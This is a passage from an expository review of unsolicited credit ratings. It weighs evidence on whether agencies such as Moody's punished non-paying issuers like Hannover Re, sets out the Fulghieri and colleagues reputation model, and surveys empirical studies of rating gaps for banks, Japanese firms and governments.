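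Nothing in these reports shows that Hannover ever paid. It had not paid when Klein's article appeared, and the trade press reported the 2005 upgrade without saying whether that had changed. Moody's later raised the rating again, to A2. It also affirmed and withdrew Hannover's rating at the same time, on an unclear date, according to Insurance Insider's *Moody's withdraws Hannover ratings*. A company that pays for a rating normally wants it published, so the withdrawal is weak evidence that Hannover was not paying, though it could have paid for a while and then stopped.

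### Punishment or caution

The obvious alternative explanation to punishment is the limited-information hypothesis. Hannover's own press releases from December 2002 to April 2004 repeatedly attributed the low rating to Moody's lack of inside information and did not mention any demand for a fee. The remark that Haas remembered is also ambiguous. The Moody's official could have meant that Moody's sold better grades, or he could honestly have expected the grade to improve because a company that buys a rating normally opens its books to the analysts.

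The trouble with limited information is that Moody's lacked inside information from the start, yet its distance from S&P changed a great deal.

| Date | Moody's | S&P | Gap in notches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1998 | Aa2 | AA+ | 1 |
| December 2002 | A2 | AA | 3 |
| 25 March 2003 | Baa1 | AA | 5 |
| 15 April 2003 | Baa1 | AA- | 4 |
| Spring 2005 | A3 | AA- | 3 |

The S&P grade for 1998 is inferred from Klein's statement that Moody's was one notch lower. A fixed discount for missing information would have kept the gap constant. Caution could still explain the change if Moody's worried more about missing information when the industry was in trouble and less once the industry recovered. Part of the gap may also have come from S&P, which Hannover paid and which could have been too generous. Fitch's rating of A+ in November 2005 was closer to S&P's grade than to Moody's (Insurance Journal, *Fitch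 Rates Hannover Re ‘A+’*, 2005), but the article does not say whether Hannover paid Fitch too.

Some of what Moody's did is also hard to explain as punishment. It gave Hannover a high grade just after the first refusal, waited two years before changing even the outlook, and raised the rating while the company was still refusing to pay. Punishment could still explain this if Moody's started high to leave room for threats and gave up once they had failed. But then the theory would fit high grades, low grades and upgrades equally well, so none of them would be evidence for it.

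Moody's was approaching Hannover repeatedly, so almost any downgrade would have come soon after a refusal, including the suspicious-looking cut that followed the Monte Carlo meeting. There was also an ordinary reason for a downgrade, since 2001 was the only year in ten in which Hannover missed its own target for return on equity, according to Insurance Journal's *S&P, Best See No Effect on Hannover Re Ratings* (2005). The official's reported remark about the analyst is more troubling because it presented a change of analyst as a reason to buy a rating, though it may have been only an attempt to remove a grievance.

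That conversation, like the one Haas described, is known only from Hannover's side. Klein's article gives no account from the Moody's officials, and Haas had become finance chief of Hannover's parent company by the time he spoke to Klein. Larry Mayewski, an A.M. Best executive, told Klein he thought Moody's was using unsolicited ratings to win customers such as Hannover, but A.M. Best was competing for their fees. Sean Egan of Egan-Jones, another competitor, cited the case to senators as an example of coercion and gave them the article, but his testimony added no evidence to Klein's.

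Better evidence would separate the effect of the fee from the effect of the information that usually comes with it. If two reinsurers with similar public accounts both refused to pay, but the one that showed Moody's its confidential figures got the higher grade, information would be the likelier explanation. If a company that paid but disclosed nothing extra got a higher grade, the fee would be suspect. Moody's internal records could settle the matter more directly. Raymond McDaniel, its president, told the senators in 2005 that Moody's prohibited its rating committees from considering commercial matters. The minutes of the March 2003 meeting might show whether the committee knew about the sales talks, and whether the analysts had recommended a higher grade than Moody's published.

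### Other complaints in the *Washington Post*

Klein collected complaints about all three large agencies. One came from Northern Trust, which had received bills for ratings it did not request. James Kaplan, then the bank's associate general counsel, told the SEC in a letter that the practice was "prone to abuse". Klein does not say which agencies sent the bills or suggest that any of them lowered a rating. Still, the bank paid some of the bills, so it evidently thought the agencies' goodwill was worth money.

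An investment banker who advised a poor school district in the American Southwest described another kind of pressure. He planned to save the district less than $10,000 by dropping S&P and keeping Moody's, which charged less. S&P told him the district could pay $5,000 or lose all of its S&P ratings. He feared investors would read a withdrawal as bad news, and the district went on paying both agencies. An S&P executive said the firm withdrew ratings only when it lacked the information to reach a conclusion. The banker would not give his name or the district's, so his story is hard to check. If it is accurate, S&P could put pressure on a borrower by threatening to withdraw its ratings, without publishing a low one.

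Simon Property, the largest owner of regional shopping malls in the United States, had the opposite experience. It dropped Fitch as a paid rater in the late 1990s, but Fitch continued to rate it. Some Simon officials were dismayed that Fitch did not disclose that the company had not cooperated. Fitch said that a duty to disclose this would "inappropriately interfere in the editorial process" of rating agencies. Klein does not report the grade or say that Simon thought it too low.

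## A model in which the threat of a bad rating raises fees

Fulghieri and colleagues, who cite Hannover Re as a motivating example, built a model in which an agency profits from the threat of a bad rating without carrying it out against a sound borrower. Spatt's puzzle left open why a borrower would believe such a threat, since an agency seems to gain nothing by giving a good borrower a bad rating. In the model, the agency gains reputation. Investors worry that agencies inflate ratings for paying customers, so they take a bad rating as a sign that this agency does not. The practice always raises fees, but it can make ratings either more or less reliable.

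### Firms, investors and two types of agency

The model has two periods, a single rating agency, investors, and firms that need money. In each period a firm has a project with probability β. The project costs I and pays R if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A share α of projects are good and succeed with probability q, while the rest are bad and always fail. Firms know which kind they have, but investors know only the shares. An average project is worth funding (αqR > I). Firms have no capital of their own and care about their current market value. A firm that cannot fund its project becomes worthless, but a firm with no project in the first period still has some value because it may get one in the second.

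The agency is either ethical, and always reports what it knows, or opportunistic, and reports whatever earns it the most over the two periods. Both types charge the same fees, and investors can't tell them apart. The agency's reputation, μ, is the probability investors assign to it being ethical.

Each period, the firm first decides whether to request a rating. If it does, the agency learns the quality of the project at no cost. If it doesn't, the agency learns the quality only with probability δ, and otherwise cannot distinguish the firm from one without a project. The agency then privately offers a high or low rating at a price. If the firm accepts, it pays and the agency publishes the rating as solicited. If it declines, the agency can publish nothing or publish an unsolicited rating, which need not match the one it offered. Investors see only what the agency publishes. They decide whether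 to fund the project and later see whether it succeeded. They revise the agency's reputation after the rating and again after the outcome.

The fee is a fraction γ of the value that the rating adds to the firm. This fraction represents the agency's bargaining power, and at γ = 1 the agency takes the whole gain.

### Why reputation cannot stop all inflation

Fulghieri and colleagues first solve the model for an agency that can publish only the ratings firms buy. No firm buys a low rating, because an unrated firm may simply have no project, whereas a low-rated firm certainly has a bad one. Every firm with a project requests a rating, since it can always turn down a low one. The fee for a high rating in the first period is

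φ = γ(V_H − I − V_0),

where V_H is the value of a high-rated firm before it pays for the project, and V_0 is the value of an unrated firm.

In the second period an opportunistic agency has no future business to protect, so it sells a high rating to any firm. In the first period it weighs the fee from a bad firm against the harm to its reputation if the project fails. It sells high ratings to bad firms with a probability p that is always above zero. If investors believed that even opportunistic agencies never sold high ratings to bad firms, they would blame every default on bad luck. An agency could then sell those ratings without harming its reputation.

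Investors allow for this and pay less for high-rated firms than they would if they fully trusted the agency. A better reputation raises V_H and therefore the fee, so the agency has a reason to protect its reputation.

### What a firm will pay to avoid a bad rating

In a simplified example, a firm is worth 100 with a good rating, 90 with none and 80 with a bad one, after the cost of its project but before any fee. If the agency leaves the firm unrated when it refuses to pay, the firm will pay at most 10 for the good rating. If the agency instead publishes an unsolicited bad rating, the firm will pay up to 20. An agency that captures half of the gain (γ = 1/2) can therefore raise its fee from 5 to 10 for the same good rating.

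The example treats the three values as fixed, but in the model they depend on what investors believe about the agency. If the agency gives high ratings to more bad firms, investors trust those ratings less, and the value of a highly rated firm falls below 100. The value of an unrated firm, 90, depends on how many unrated firms are hiding bad projects. The value of a firm with a bad rating, 80, depends on investors believing that the rating is accurate. If they thought the agency gave bad ratings to good firms that refused to pay, a bad rating would lower a firm's value less.

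Fulghieri and colleagues therefore look for an equilibrium, in which everyone does the best they can given what the others do, and investors' beliefs are correct. In that equilibrium only firms with bad projects receive bad ratings, so investors value those firms at zero. The fee for a high rating becomes

φ̂ = γ(V̂_H − I),

where the hats mark values in the system with unsolicited ratings. The firm no longer has a valuable alternative to subtract. For an agency of given reputation, this fee is higher than the fee in the system without unsolicited ratings, even after investors have adjusted what they will pay for high-rated firms.

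Bad firms now face a harder choice about whether to request a rating. A request may get them a flattering grade from an opportunistic agency, but it also reveals their quality, and an agency that does not flatter them will publish a bad rating. If they don't request one, the agency may never find out about their project, and investors may assume they have no project. So in the first period, bad firms may request a rating only some of the time, while good firms always request one.

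### Why the agency would carry out the threat

The agency would publish a bad rating after a refusal because doing so improves its reputation. In an example with 100 agencies, 20 are ethical and 80 are opportunistic, and each rates one firm. Forty percent of the firms are good, and good firms repay three times out of four. The opportunistic agencies give good ratings to half of the bad firms they rate. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from solving the model.

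| What investors see | Ethical agencies | Opportunistic agencies | Chance that the agency is ethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| High rating | 8 | 56 | 12.5% |
| High rating, then repayment | 6 | 24 | 20% |
| High rating, then default | 2 | 32 | 6% |
| Bad unsolicited rating | 12 | 24 | 33% |

A high rating immediately makes investors more suspicious of the agency, because opportunistic agencies give more of them. Repayment only restores the agency's reputation to where it began. A bad rating is the only result in the table that improves the agency's reputation.

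An agency that never publishes unsolicited ratings also improves its reputation when it turns a bad firm away, but by less, because investors see only that the firm is unrated, and the firm may not have had a project. In this example, if one firm in five has no project, investors who see an unrated firm raise their estimate of the chance that the agency is ethical to about 28%, compared with 33% after a published bad rating.

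The threat of a bad rating is credible because, once a firm has refused to pay, publishing one is the agency's most profitable move, even if it knows that the firm is good. The agency has already lost the fee, and investors reward bad ratings that look honest. Investors can't tell whether the rating is honest, and the firm can't raise the money that would let it prove the rating wrong.

A good firm expects a bad rating if it refuses to pay, so it buys the high rating and the agency never has to punish it. Fulghieri and colleagues call the threat "latent" for this reason. Hannover Re's long refusal fits the model poorly, because a good firm in the model never refuses.

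The threat also works only if the firm distrusts the agency. An ethical agency would give a good firm a high rating even if the firm refused to pay. A firm that pays keeps a share 1 − γ of the gain for certain, while a firm that refuses keeps the whole gain with probability μ and otherwise gets nothing. When μ is high, refusing is attractive, so the equilibrium holds only for an agency with a fairly poor reputation. Such an agency also has little reputation to lose by giving bad firms high ratings, so the threat works best for agencies whose high ratings are least reliable. Fulghieri and colleagues show that when μ is close to zero, this inflation becomes worse as μ falls.

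### Lower ratings without a downward bias

In equilibrium, every good firm whose project the agency knows about buys a high rating. Unsolicited ratings therefore go only to bad firms whose ratings the agency has not inflated, so they are all low and correct, while some solicited ratings are too high. The gap between the two groups comes partly from real differences in quality and partly from inflated ratings for paying customers, but not from the agency marking down firms that do not pay.

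This resembles the flattering agency in the earlier table of three agencies, except that an opportunistic agency would mark down a good firm that refused to pay. A payment gap therefore exists for good firms too, but nobody observes it because they all pay. Published ratings could show no downward bias even when the threat of a bad rating raises every fee. This supports the bankers who told Klein that unsolicited ratings look rare because companies give in, although it doesn't show that agencies behaved this way.

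Fulghieri and colleagues infer that firms with the same grade should perform equally well afterwards, whether or not they requested the rating. This goes somewhat beyond their model, which has only two grades. Every high rating is solicited and every low one unsolicited, so the two groups cannot be compared at the same grade. On a longer scale, inflated solicited ratings could also place weaker paying firms at a given grade. Firms with unsolicited ratings would then do better than paying firms with the same grade, even though the agency had punished no one. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2017), in *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies*, raise the same ambiguity by asking whether unsolicited ratings are artificially low or solicited ones artificially high.

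### When standards become stricter or laxer

Unsolicited ratings change an opportunistic agency's incentives in two ways. Publishing a bad rating improves the agency's reputation more than leaving a firm unrated, so the agency gains more by refusing to inflate ratings. But it can also charge more for a high rating, which makes inflating ratings more profitable.

The outcome depends on γ, the agency's bargaining power. Suppose a firm is worth 100 with a high rating and nothing with a bad one. If it would be worth 5 unrated, the threat of a bad rating raises the maximum fee it will pay from 95 to 100. If it would be worth 60 unrated, the threat raises the maximum from 40 to 100. In the model, the value of an unrated firm is the profit it may keep from a later project. When γ is high, the agency will take most of that profit, so an unrated firm is worth little and the threat barely raises the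 fee. The effect on reputation then outweighs the effect on the fee, and ratings become stricter. When γ is low, an unrated firm has more to lose and the fee rises by more, so rating inflation can increase. Unsolicited ratings therefore do the most good when the agency already captures most of the value of its ratings.

Fulghieri and colleagues measure welfare as the total expected value of the projects that firms undertake, after costs. Good firms with high ratings get funded in both systems, so the difference in welfare comes from bad firms. Each bad project that investors fund wastes its whole cost, I, so welfare rises when fewer ratings are inflated. Inflated ratings also raise the cost of capital for good borrowers, because investors cannot distinguish them from bad firms with the same rating. The measure excludes the fee because it only moves money from the firm to the agency. A rise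 in welfare therefore does not mean that borrowers are better off, and it would not address a school district's complaint that an agency had forced it to pay.

The proofs of both results rely on extreme cases. For stricter standards, the proof starts from γ = 1. But when γ is close to 1, a good firm must hand over nearly the whole gain, so it has little reason to buy a rating and will take its chances on a free one unless it is almost sure that the agency is opportunistic. For laxer standards, the proof takes γ close to zero and assumes that almost all projects are good. But the proof that the threat equilibrium exists requires β to exceed α/(1 − α), which is possible only if bad projects outnumber good ones. If 40% of projects are good, more than two-thirds of firms must have a project. Fulghieri and colleagues caution that their equilibria exist only for certain values and may not be the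 only ones. Their reasoning about the two incentives is persuasive, but a regulator can't use the results to determine which effect would be stronger in a real market.

The model's other predictions do not depend on this comparison. In both systems, an opportunistic agency inflates ratings more when successful projects pay more, because its immediate fee grows by more than the future fees it risks losing. If payoffs rise in booms, agencies will relax their standards when investors are most eager to lend. An opportunistic agency with more bargaining power (γ) also inflates more when it sells only solicited ratings. With unsolicited ratings, γ does not affect how often it gives a good rating to a firm it knows to be bad, because γ then scales current and future fees by the same proportion.

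### Testing the assumptions

Fulghieri and colleagues deliberately leave out competition between agencies. They argue that the model needs only an agency with some market power, since reputation has no value to a business that earns no profit from it, and that γ can stand for competitive pressure. But rivals' ratings could also affect the threat in another way. A bad rating that contradicts two paid ones, as Moody's rating of Hannover did, might make investors doubt the agency that published it, so that carrying out the threat would damage its reputation. However, investors who suspected the paid agencies of flattery might instead think better of the one that disagreed.

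The model also assumes that investors know which ratings are unsolicited. Fulghieri and colleagues base this on current practice, but it was seldom true before 2004. The label hardly matters within the model, because no firm buys a low rating and investors can therefore infer that any low rating is unsolicited. Real scales have many grades, and borrowers do pay for middling ones, so investors in the 1990s could not have inferred from a grade such as Baa1 whether the borrower had paid. A label could strengthen the threat by showing that the agency had not been paid, or weaken it if investors learned to discount unsolicited ratings as possible punishment.

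A more serious weakness is that a firm with a bad rating in the model cannot fund its project, so it can never cast doubt on the rating by repaying. Real companies with poor ratings often borrow and repay for years. Fulghieri and colleagues reply that the threat would survive even if some low-rated firms obtained funds and succeeded, because investors would attribute their success to luck. But investors would do this only if they were certain that the agency never deliberately underrated firms. If they thought it might, each success would count against the agency, and one that punished good firms would gradually lose the reputation that made the punishment worthwhile.

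The model also requires that firms care about their market value in the short run, a condition Fulghieri and colleagues describe as crucial. A school district in the middle of a bond sale clearly meets it. A company with no need to borrow for several years could ignore a bad rating and wait for its accounts to show that the agency was wrong.

### Later theories that do without a threat

Unsolicited ratings of government debt are hard to explain with the model. *Selection in Unsolicited Ratings* (Gibert, 2017) examines Moody's ratings of governments from 2010 to 2015. The average unsolicited rating was A2, three notches above the average solicited rating of Baa2. Controlling for debt, income, inflation and other characteristics reduced the gap to about one and a half notches. Fulghieri and colleagues suggest that reputation may explain why agencies rate governments without being paid. But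 in their model, agencies gain reputation by publishing bad ratings, and high unsolicited ratings never appear in equilibrium.

Gibert changes two of the usual assumptions. In her model, the agency decides whether to publish an unsolicited rating before the borrower decides whether to request one, and borrowers don't expect the agency to publish a bad rating that it knows to be false. Unsolicited ratings cost the agency money to produce, but the publicity lets it charge more for solicited ones, so they raise fees in this model too, even though borrowers fear no retaliation. Selection can make unsolicited ratings higher or lower than solicited ones, depending on how common unsolicited ratings are in a market. The model cannot show that agencies make no threats, because Gibert assumes that borrowers have none to fear.

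The theory in *Information content of unsolicited credit ratings and incentives of rating agencies* (Byoun, 2014) centers on who pays the agency. Firms request ratings to signal their quality, and agencies issue unsolicited ones from public information. When subscribers pay the agency for accuracy, unsolicited ratings are likely to reveal how good firms are. This is plausible because an agency that takes no money from borrowers gains nothing by frightening them. According to Gibert, however, Byoun simply assumes that the agency must rate every firm, so his theory does not solve Spatt's puzzle.

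Zhao, Moreira and Wang explain low unsolicited ratings by what an agency infers when a firm does not request a rating. If firms in decline are less likely to request one, the agency can reasonably treat the lack of a request as a warning and rate more conservatively. A healthy firm that skipped the request only to save the fee would then get a lower rating than it deserved. This would look like punishment to the firm, even though the agency had only judged it by the likely condition of firms that do not request ratings.

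Sangiorgi and Spatt allow for both selection and implicit punishment. They also note that securities regulators tried to discourage unsolicited ratings in the early 2000s, seeing them as a way to extort fees, but later encouraged them as a benchmark for judging solicited ones. They compare this to the economic theory of the second best, in which one market flaw can be worth tolerating if it offsets another. The model of Fulghieri and colleagues has such a trade-off, since the power to threaten borrowers can reduce the inflation of ratings for those who pay. But this can fail if the higher fees make inflating ratings more tempting.

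Fees might help distinguish between these theories, although grades cannot. If an agency's fees rose after it began publishing unsolicited ratings because it had become better known, there would be no particular reason for the increase to fall more heavily on borrowers who could have managed without a rating. If fees rose because of the threat of a bad rating, those borrowers should face the largest increases, since they have the most to lose when they can no longer stay unrated.

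## Studies of why unsolicited ratings are lower

Most studies of banks and companies find that unsolicited ratings are lower than solicited ones, by amounts ranging from under one notch to more than three. Weaker finances among the issuers with unsolicited ratings explain part of the gap. The rest could come from weaknesses that the accounts do not show, caution by the agencies, inflated ratings for paying customers, or punishment of issuers that do not pay, and no test so far cleanly separates these explanations. Unsolicited ratings of governments are higher than solicited ones, which punishment cannot explain.

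### How selection alone can produce a gap

Suppose an agency grades 100 firms on a numerical scale where higher is better. Fifty strong firms deserve an 8 and fifty weak ones a 5. All the strong firms request ratings, but only ten of the weak ones do, and the agency rates the other forty without a request. Every firm gets the grade it deserves. The solicited ratings average 7.5, because (50 × 8 + 10 × 5) ÷ 60 = 7.5, while the unsolicited ones average 5. The gap of 2.5 notches arises entirely because weak firms are less likely to request ratings.

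If the accounts showed which firms were weak, a researcher could compare the ten weak firms that paid with the forty that did not, and the gap would disappear. But if the weakness was something only the managers knew about, such as a lawsuit they expected to lose, all 100 firms would look alike on paper. The researcher would then find a gap between the firms that paid and those that did not, and could easily mistake it for bias.

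Stronger firms seem to request ratings more often. In *Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings*, Poon and Chan (2010) studied S&P's ratings of non-financial companies from 1998 to 2003. Larger and more profitable companies were more likely to seek a rating, while those with more debt were less likely to. So at least some of the gap in the raw averages comes from selection.

### How large the gap is

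Gibert collected the largest dataset, about 164,000 year-end ratings that S&P gave to nearly 18,000 borrowers between 1996 and 2016. About 8% were unsolicited, and financial firms received 88% of those. Among borrowers in the same country, sector and year, unsolicited ratings averaged 2.4 notches lower than solicited ones. Nearly all of this gap came from financial firms and from Japan. Outside those two groups, unsolicited ratings were about a quarter of a notch higher.

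These comparisons do not adjust for each borrower's financial health. Gibert also adjusted for earnings, debt, size and similar measures in a smaller sample of mostly large listed companies. After this adjustment, unsolicited ratings were 1.8 notches lower for banks and 1.7 notches lower for insurers, compared with about 3.5 notches lower for the whole financial sector before it. The two samples differ, so these measures may explain more or less of the gap than this suggests. In most other industries, the adjusted gap was between 0.9 and 1.4 notches. Unsolicited ratings of utilities were 2.2 notches higher, but her full data set has only 41 yearly unsolicited ratings of utilities, so a handful of companies could have produced that result.

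Earlier studies used smaller samples. According to Behr and Güttler's *Does the Stock Market react to Unsolicited Ratings?*, Poon (2003) studied 265 companies in 15 countries, so the 595 issuers in the earlier count of her sample are probably yearly observations of the same companies. Poon and Firth (2005) compared 829 solicited and 122 unsolicited Fitch ratings of banks. In *Is There a Difference Between Solicited and Unsolicited Bank Ratings*, Van Roy (2013) used one sample of banks rated by Fitch and another of banks rated by S&P.

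Moody's, the agency at the centre of the Jefferson County and Hannover Re disputes, issues few unsolicited ratings of companies, which limits what researchers can learn about it. Zhao, Moreira and Wang (2021), in *Is Solicitation Status Related to Rating Conservatism and Rating Quality?*, found 40 suitable listed firms with unsolicited Moody's ratings between 2010 and 2017, 31 of them banks or other financial firms. The average unsolicited rating was between Baa1 and Baa2, slightly less than one notch below the average for comparable paying firms.

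| Study | Ratings | Unsolicited ratings compared with solicited | Main explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poon (2003) | S&P, companies, 1998–2000 | Lower | Weaker finances, except in Japan |
| Poon and Firth (2005) | Fitch, banks, 2002 | Lower after adjusting for finances | Finances do not account for the gap |
| Poon and Chan | S&P, non-financial companies, 1998–2003 | Lower after correcting for selection | Selection is only part of it |
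| Van Roy | Fitch and S&P, banks | Lower after adjusting for finances | Reliance on public information |
| Gibert | S&P, all sectors, 1996–2016 | Banks 1.8 notches lower after adjustment | Selection |
| Zhao and colleagues | Moody's, mostly banks, 2010–2017 | 0.7 to 0.8 notches lower after matching | Selection |

The studies all find that unsolicited ratings are lower for banks, but they cover different agencies and periods, and half of them also include non-financial companies. Differences in the size of the gap may therefore reflect the samples as much as the agencies.

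### Correcting for weaknesses that the accounts do not show

The simplest correction is to match each non-paying firm with paying firms that resemble it. Zhao and colleagues used accounts, region and sector to estimate how likely each firm was to have an unsolicited rating. They then compared each of the 40 non-paying firms with the two, three or four paying firms whose estimates were closest. This reduced the rating gap only slightly, from about 0.9 notches to between 0.7 and 0.8. But matching accounts only for the characteristics used to make the estimates, so it would not correct for differences such as a hidden lawsuit.

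Poon and Chan also tried to correct for hidden differences. With methods of this kind, the researcher first estimates how likely a firm with given characteristics is to request a rating. A firm that looks unlikely to request one but does may have a strength that isn't in the data, and a firm that looks likely to request one but doesn't may have a hidden weakness. The researcher then allows for this when comparing grades. After the correction, the unsolicited ratings were still lower on average.

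The correction is most convincing when something affects a firm's decision to request a rating but does not directly affect its credit. For instance, if ratings happened to cost less in one region for reasons unrelated to firms' credit, a researcher could compare regions. Such differences are hard to find. In Poon and Chan's data, size, profitability and debt influenced both whether companies sought ratings and what grades they received. Growth opportunities also influenced requests, but they probably affect a company's ability to repay as well.

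Another approach is to compare two agencies' ratings of the same company, so that its finances cannot explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues divided firms that paid S&P or Fitch by whether they also paid Moody's. On average, Moody's gave higher ratings than the other agency did to firms that paid it, and lower ratings to firms that did not.

Zhao and colleagues interpret this as self-selection, with Moody's treating the lack of a request as a warning sign. This explanation is hard to accept for firms that had requested a rating from S&P or Fitch, because a firm with something to hide has little reason to show it to one agency and keep it from another. If S&P or Fitch had seen confidential information and still gave a higher grade, the information probably was not very damaging.

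The result could mean that an agency inflates its customers' ratings or marks down everyone else's, but it could also come from honest disagreement between agencies. Suppose Moody's rates one company one notch higher than S&P does and another one notch lower. The first company hires both agencies, and the second hires only S&P. Moody's will then look generous to its customers and harsh to the rest, even though it would have given each company the same rating whether or not the company hired it.

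### Japanese companies

Complaints about unsolicited ratings were especially strong in Japan. Behr and Güttler report that in 1999 the Japan Center for International Finance accused American agencies of damaging the standing of Japanese firms with unsolicited ratings that were generally lower than the solicited ratings of Japanese agencies. That comparison can't show the effect of payment, since the American agencies may have been stricter with everyone.

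Poon's comparison is better because it uses ratings from a single agency. The companies that had not sought a rating from S&P were financially weaker, but selection did not explain the gap for the Japanese companies in her sample. Gibert's figures for industrial and other non-financial companies are consistent with this. Outside Japan, their unsolicited ratings were only about 0.2 notches lower than the solicited ratings of companies in the same country, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Japan, the gap was about 3.4 notches. Among financial firms, unsolicited ratings were more than three notches lower everywhere, so Japan hardly stood out.

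Companies' financial accounts explain some of the Japanese gap. When Gibert allowed for them in a smaller sample covering all sectors, being Japanese added 1.2 notches to the gap, compared with 1.9 notches before. S&P also marked these unsolicited ratings "pi", for public information, and had no inside information about the companies that had not paid. A foreign agency could have produced the remaining gap by being cautious about Japanese accounts, without wanting to punish anyone.

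Behr and Güttler also looked at companies that later began to pay S&P. Among these, Japanese companies were less likely than companies from other countries to be upgraded. If S&P had been giving Japanese companies low ratings to win their business, it should have raised the ratings of those that began to pay. The Japanese companies may have been getting weaker for other reasons, but the result is still evidence against the idea that S&P singled them out for punishment.

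### What happened to issuers after they were rated

A rating is a forecast, so researchers can check it against later defaults. If an agency punishes issuers that don't pay by lowering their ratings one notch, those rated 5 deserve a 6 and should default less often than paying issuers rated 5.

This is the default test. To see its limits, suppose that the default rate is 1% for issuers deserving a 6, 2% for those deserving a 5 and 4% for those deserving a 4. The table shows how often issuers with a published grade of 5 would default.

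| What the agency does | Paying issuers | Non-paying issuers |
|---|---|---|
| Grades everyone accurately | 2% | 2% |
| Takes off a notch to punish non-payers | 2% | 1% |
| Takes off a notch because it has only public data | 2% | 1% |
| Adds a notch for payers | 4% | 2% |

In the last three rows, non-payers default half as often as payers with the same grade. Punishment and caution give identical figures because the agency does the same thing in both cases, though for different reasons. Flattery gives higher default rates in both groups, but a researcher could recognise it only by knowing how often issuers with a 5 should default. That benchmark is missing because agencies use grades to rank borrowers and do not promise a fixed default rate for each grade.

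The best-known evidence of strategic behaviour concerns banks and comes from Bannier, Behr and Güttler (2010), who studied borrowers outside the United States that S&P rated between 1996 and 2006. Gibert reports that banks with unsolicited ratings defaulted less often than banks with solicited ratings of the same grade, which the study attributed to strategic behaviour by the agency. For other companies, an earlier version of the study found no link between paying for a rating and later default, according to Zhao and colleagues. Gan (2004), studying American bonds, also found no significant difference in later performance and rejected the punishment hypothesis.

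Zhao and colleagues use "strategic" for three motives: blackmailing issuers that refuse to pay, inflating the ratings of those that pay, and rating cautiously when inside information is missing. They cite Bannier and her co-authors for the third. "Strategic" does not necessarily mean punitive in this literature, so the result for banks suggests that their solicited and unsolicited grades did not mean the same thing, but an agency could have caused this without threatening anyone.

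Van Roy tried to separate caution from the other explanations. He found no evidence that better banks were more likely to pay for ratings. He concluded that unsolicited ratings were lower because they were based on public information, so a bank's rating depended on how much was available. Researchers can test this by checking whether the gap is smaller for banks that publish more, as it should be if caution causes it. An agency that wanted to punish banks for not paying would have no reason to be more lenient with those that publish more. The weakness of this test is that banks with good news may publish more.

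Because few firms in their sample defaulted, Zhao and colleagues used distance to default, which estimates how far the market value of a firm's assets is above its debts, relative to how much that value usually moves. A firm with assets worth 120, debts of 100 and typical yearly swings of 10 is about two swings from default. Firms with better Moody's ratings were further from default up to a year later, and whether they had paid for the rating made no significant difference.

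They then used the paying firms to predict the distance for non-payers with given ratings and accounts. Most of the errors were not statistically significant. Where they were, the non-payers were safer than predicted, as one would expect if their ratings were too low. Zhao and colleagues say that this also supports self-selection, but their own model predicts no difference. The sample included only 40 non-paying firms, so a modest bias could have gone undetected. The measure is also not fully independent of the ratings, because it is calculated partly from share prices. If a low rating drives down a company's share price, the company will appear closer to default and the rating will seem more accurate than it was.

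Other results in the same study suggest that Moody's unsolicited ratings were not far wrong. These ratings were no more likely than solicited ones to rise later. If they had been too low, they would tend to have risen more often as the firms proved sound. Moody's moved ahead of S&P in 11% of its actions on unsolicited ratings and 15% of its actions on solicited ones, a difference that could be due to chance. If a lack of inside information had seriously handicapped its analysts, they would probably have been slower to notice trouble at firms with unsolicited ratings.

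### How investors react

Share prices offer another test of whether investors learn anything from an unsolicited rating. Behr and Güttler studied 229 companies that received a first unsolicited rating from S&P between 1996 and 2005. From the announcement to 15 days later, the companies' shares did 1.4% worse on average than their national markets, though the evidence for this is statistically weak.

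Investors already had the public information behind these ratings, so any reaction is a little surprising. They may still have learned something from S&P's analysis, since it takes skill to collect public facts and draw the right conclusion from them. They might also have sold because they expected lenders to treat the rating as important, whether or not they agreed with it themselves. Behr and Güttler suggest a third possibility, that the ratings were bad news because they were biased downward. But a fall in price shows only that the rating was worse than investors expected, which can also happen when a rating is accurate.

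The shares of the 160 Japanese companies fell by 2.1%, while those of the other 69 companies barely moved. This difference disappeared when Behr and Güttler allowed for the grade, the size of the company, its industry and the year. So the share prices give no clear evidence that S&P treated Japanese companies differently.

Behr and Güttler also followed 55 companies, with suitable share-price data, that moved from an unsolicited to a solicited rating. This is the closest anyone has come to observing the payment gap, since the same company is rated before and after it pays. Behr and Güttler matched 25 upgrades in this group with upgrades of companies that had been paying all along, which suggests that fewer than half of the 55 were upgraded when they began to pay. More upgrades would be expected if the agency routinely marked companies down until they paid.

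Even the upgrades have several possible explanations. The agency might have stopped rating the company too low as punishment, started rating it too high to please it, or learned something reassuring from its managers. The company might also have chosen to pay because its finances were improving. Share prices did not react noticeably to the upgrades, but the shares of companies that paid and kept the same grade did worse than those of upgraded companies. Behr and Güttler conclude that investors already expected an upgrade and were disappointed when none came. If so, investors thought that paying tended to raise a company's rating, though they may have had any of these reasons in mind.

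Gibert also compared share prices and found that in several industries, companies with unsolicited ratings had lower prices than companies with solicited ratings of the same grade. She reads this as a sign that investors considered the unsolicited group weaker. However, she used the price of a single share in local currency, which depends on the currency and the number of shares issued, so the result is weak evidence of how investors valued the companies.

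### Governments and the reversed gap

The strongest challenge to the punishment hypothesis comes from government debt. S&P did not disclose until 2011 that a number of its ratings of European and Asian governments were unsolicited. It then relabeled several of these existing ratings as unsolicited to comply with a 2009 European regulation that required agencies to identify them. Data from before 2011 can therefore be misleading, because Gibert has to count any unmarked rating as solicited.

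Agencies have reasons to rate a major government whether or not it pays. Gibert found that governments were more likely to have an unsolicited rating from Moody's if they were richer, had higher grades or had more debt relative to the size of their economies. This fits the agencies' claim that they rate borrowers that interest many investors. Poon and Chan found that companies tended to have better ratings where their government did, so assessing a government can help an agency rate the country's companies. A government that expects the agency to rate it anyway has little reason to pay, as Spatt's puzzle implies.

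In 2010 and 2011, the governments Moody's rated without a request were mostly top-quality European borrowers. Later they included some of the more stable African countries, which had begun to borrow abroad more often. By 2012, about 12% of the three large agencies' ratings of governments and other public bodies in the European Union were unsolicited, compared with 5% for companies and 3% for financial firms.

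From 2011, S&P's unsolicited ratings of public bodies averaged 2.3 notches higher than its solicited ones. For national governments alone, the gap was 2.1 notches after Gibert controlled for economic conditions. The gap disappeared when she compared public bodies within the same country, though without controlling for economic conditions. It therefore seems to come from which countries have unsolicited ratings, not from how S&P treats public bodies that do not pay.

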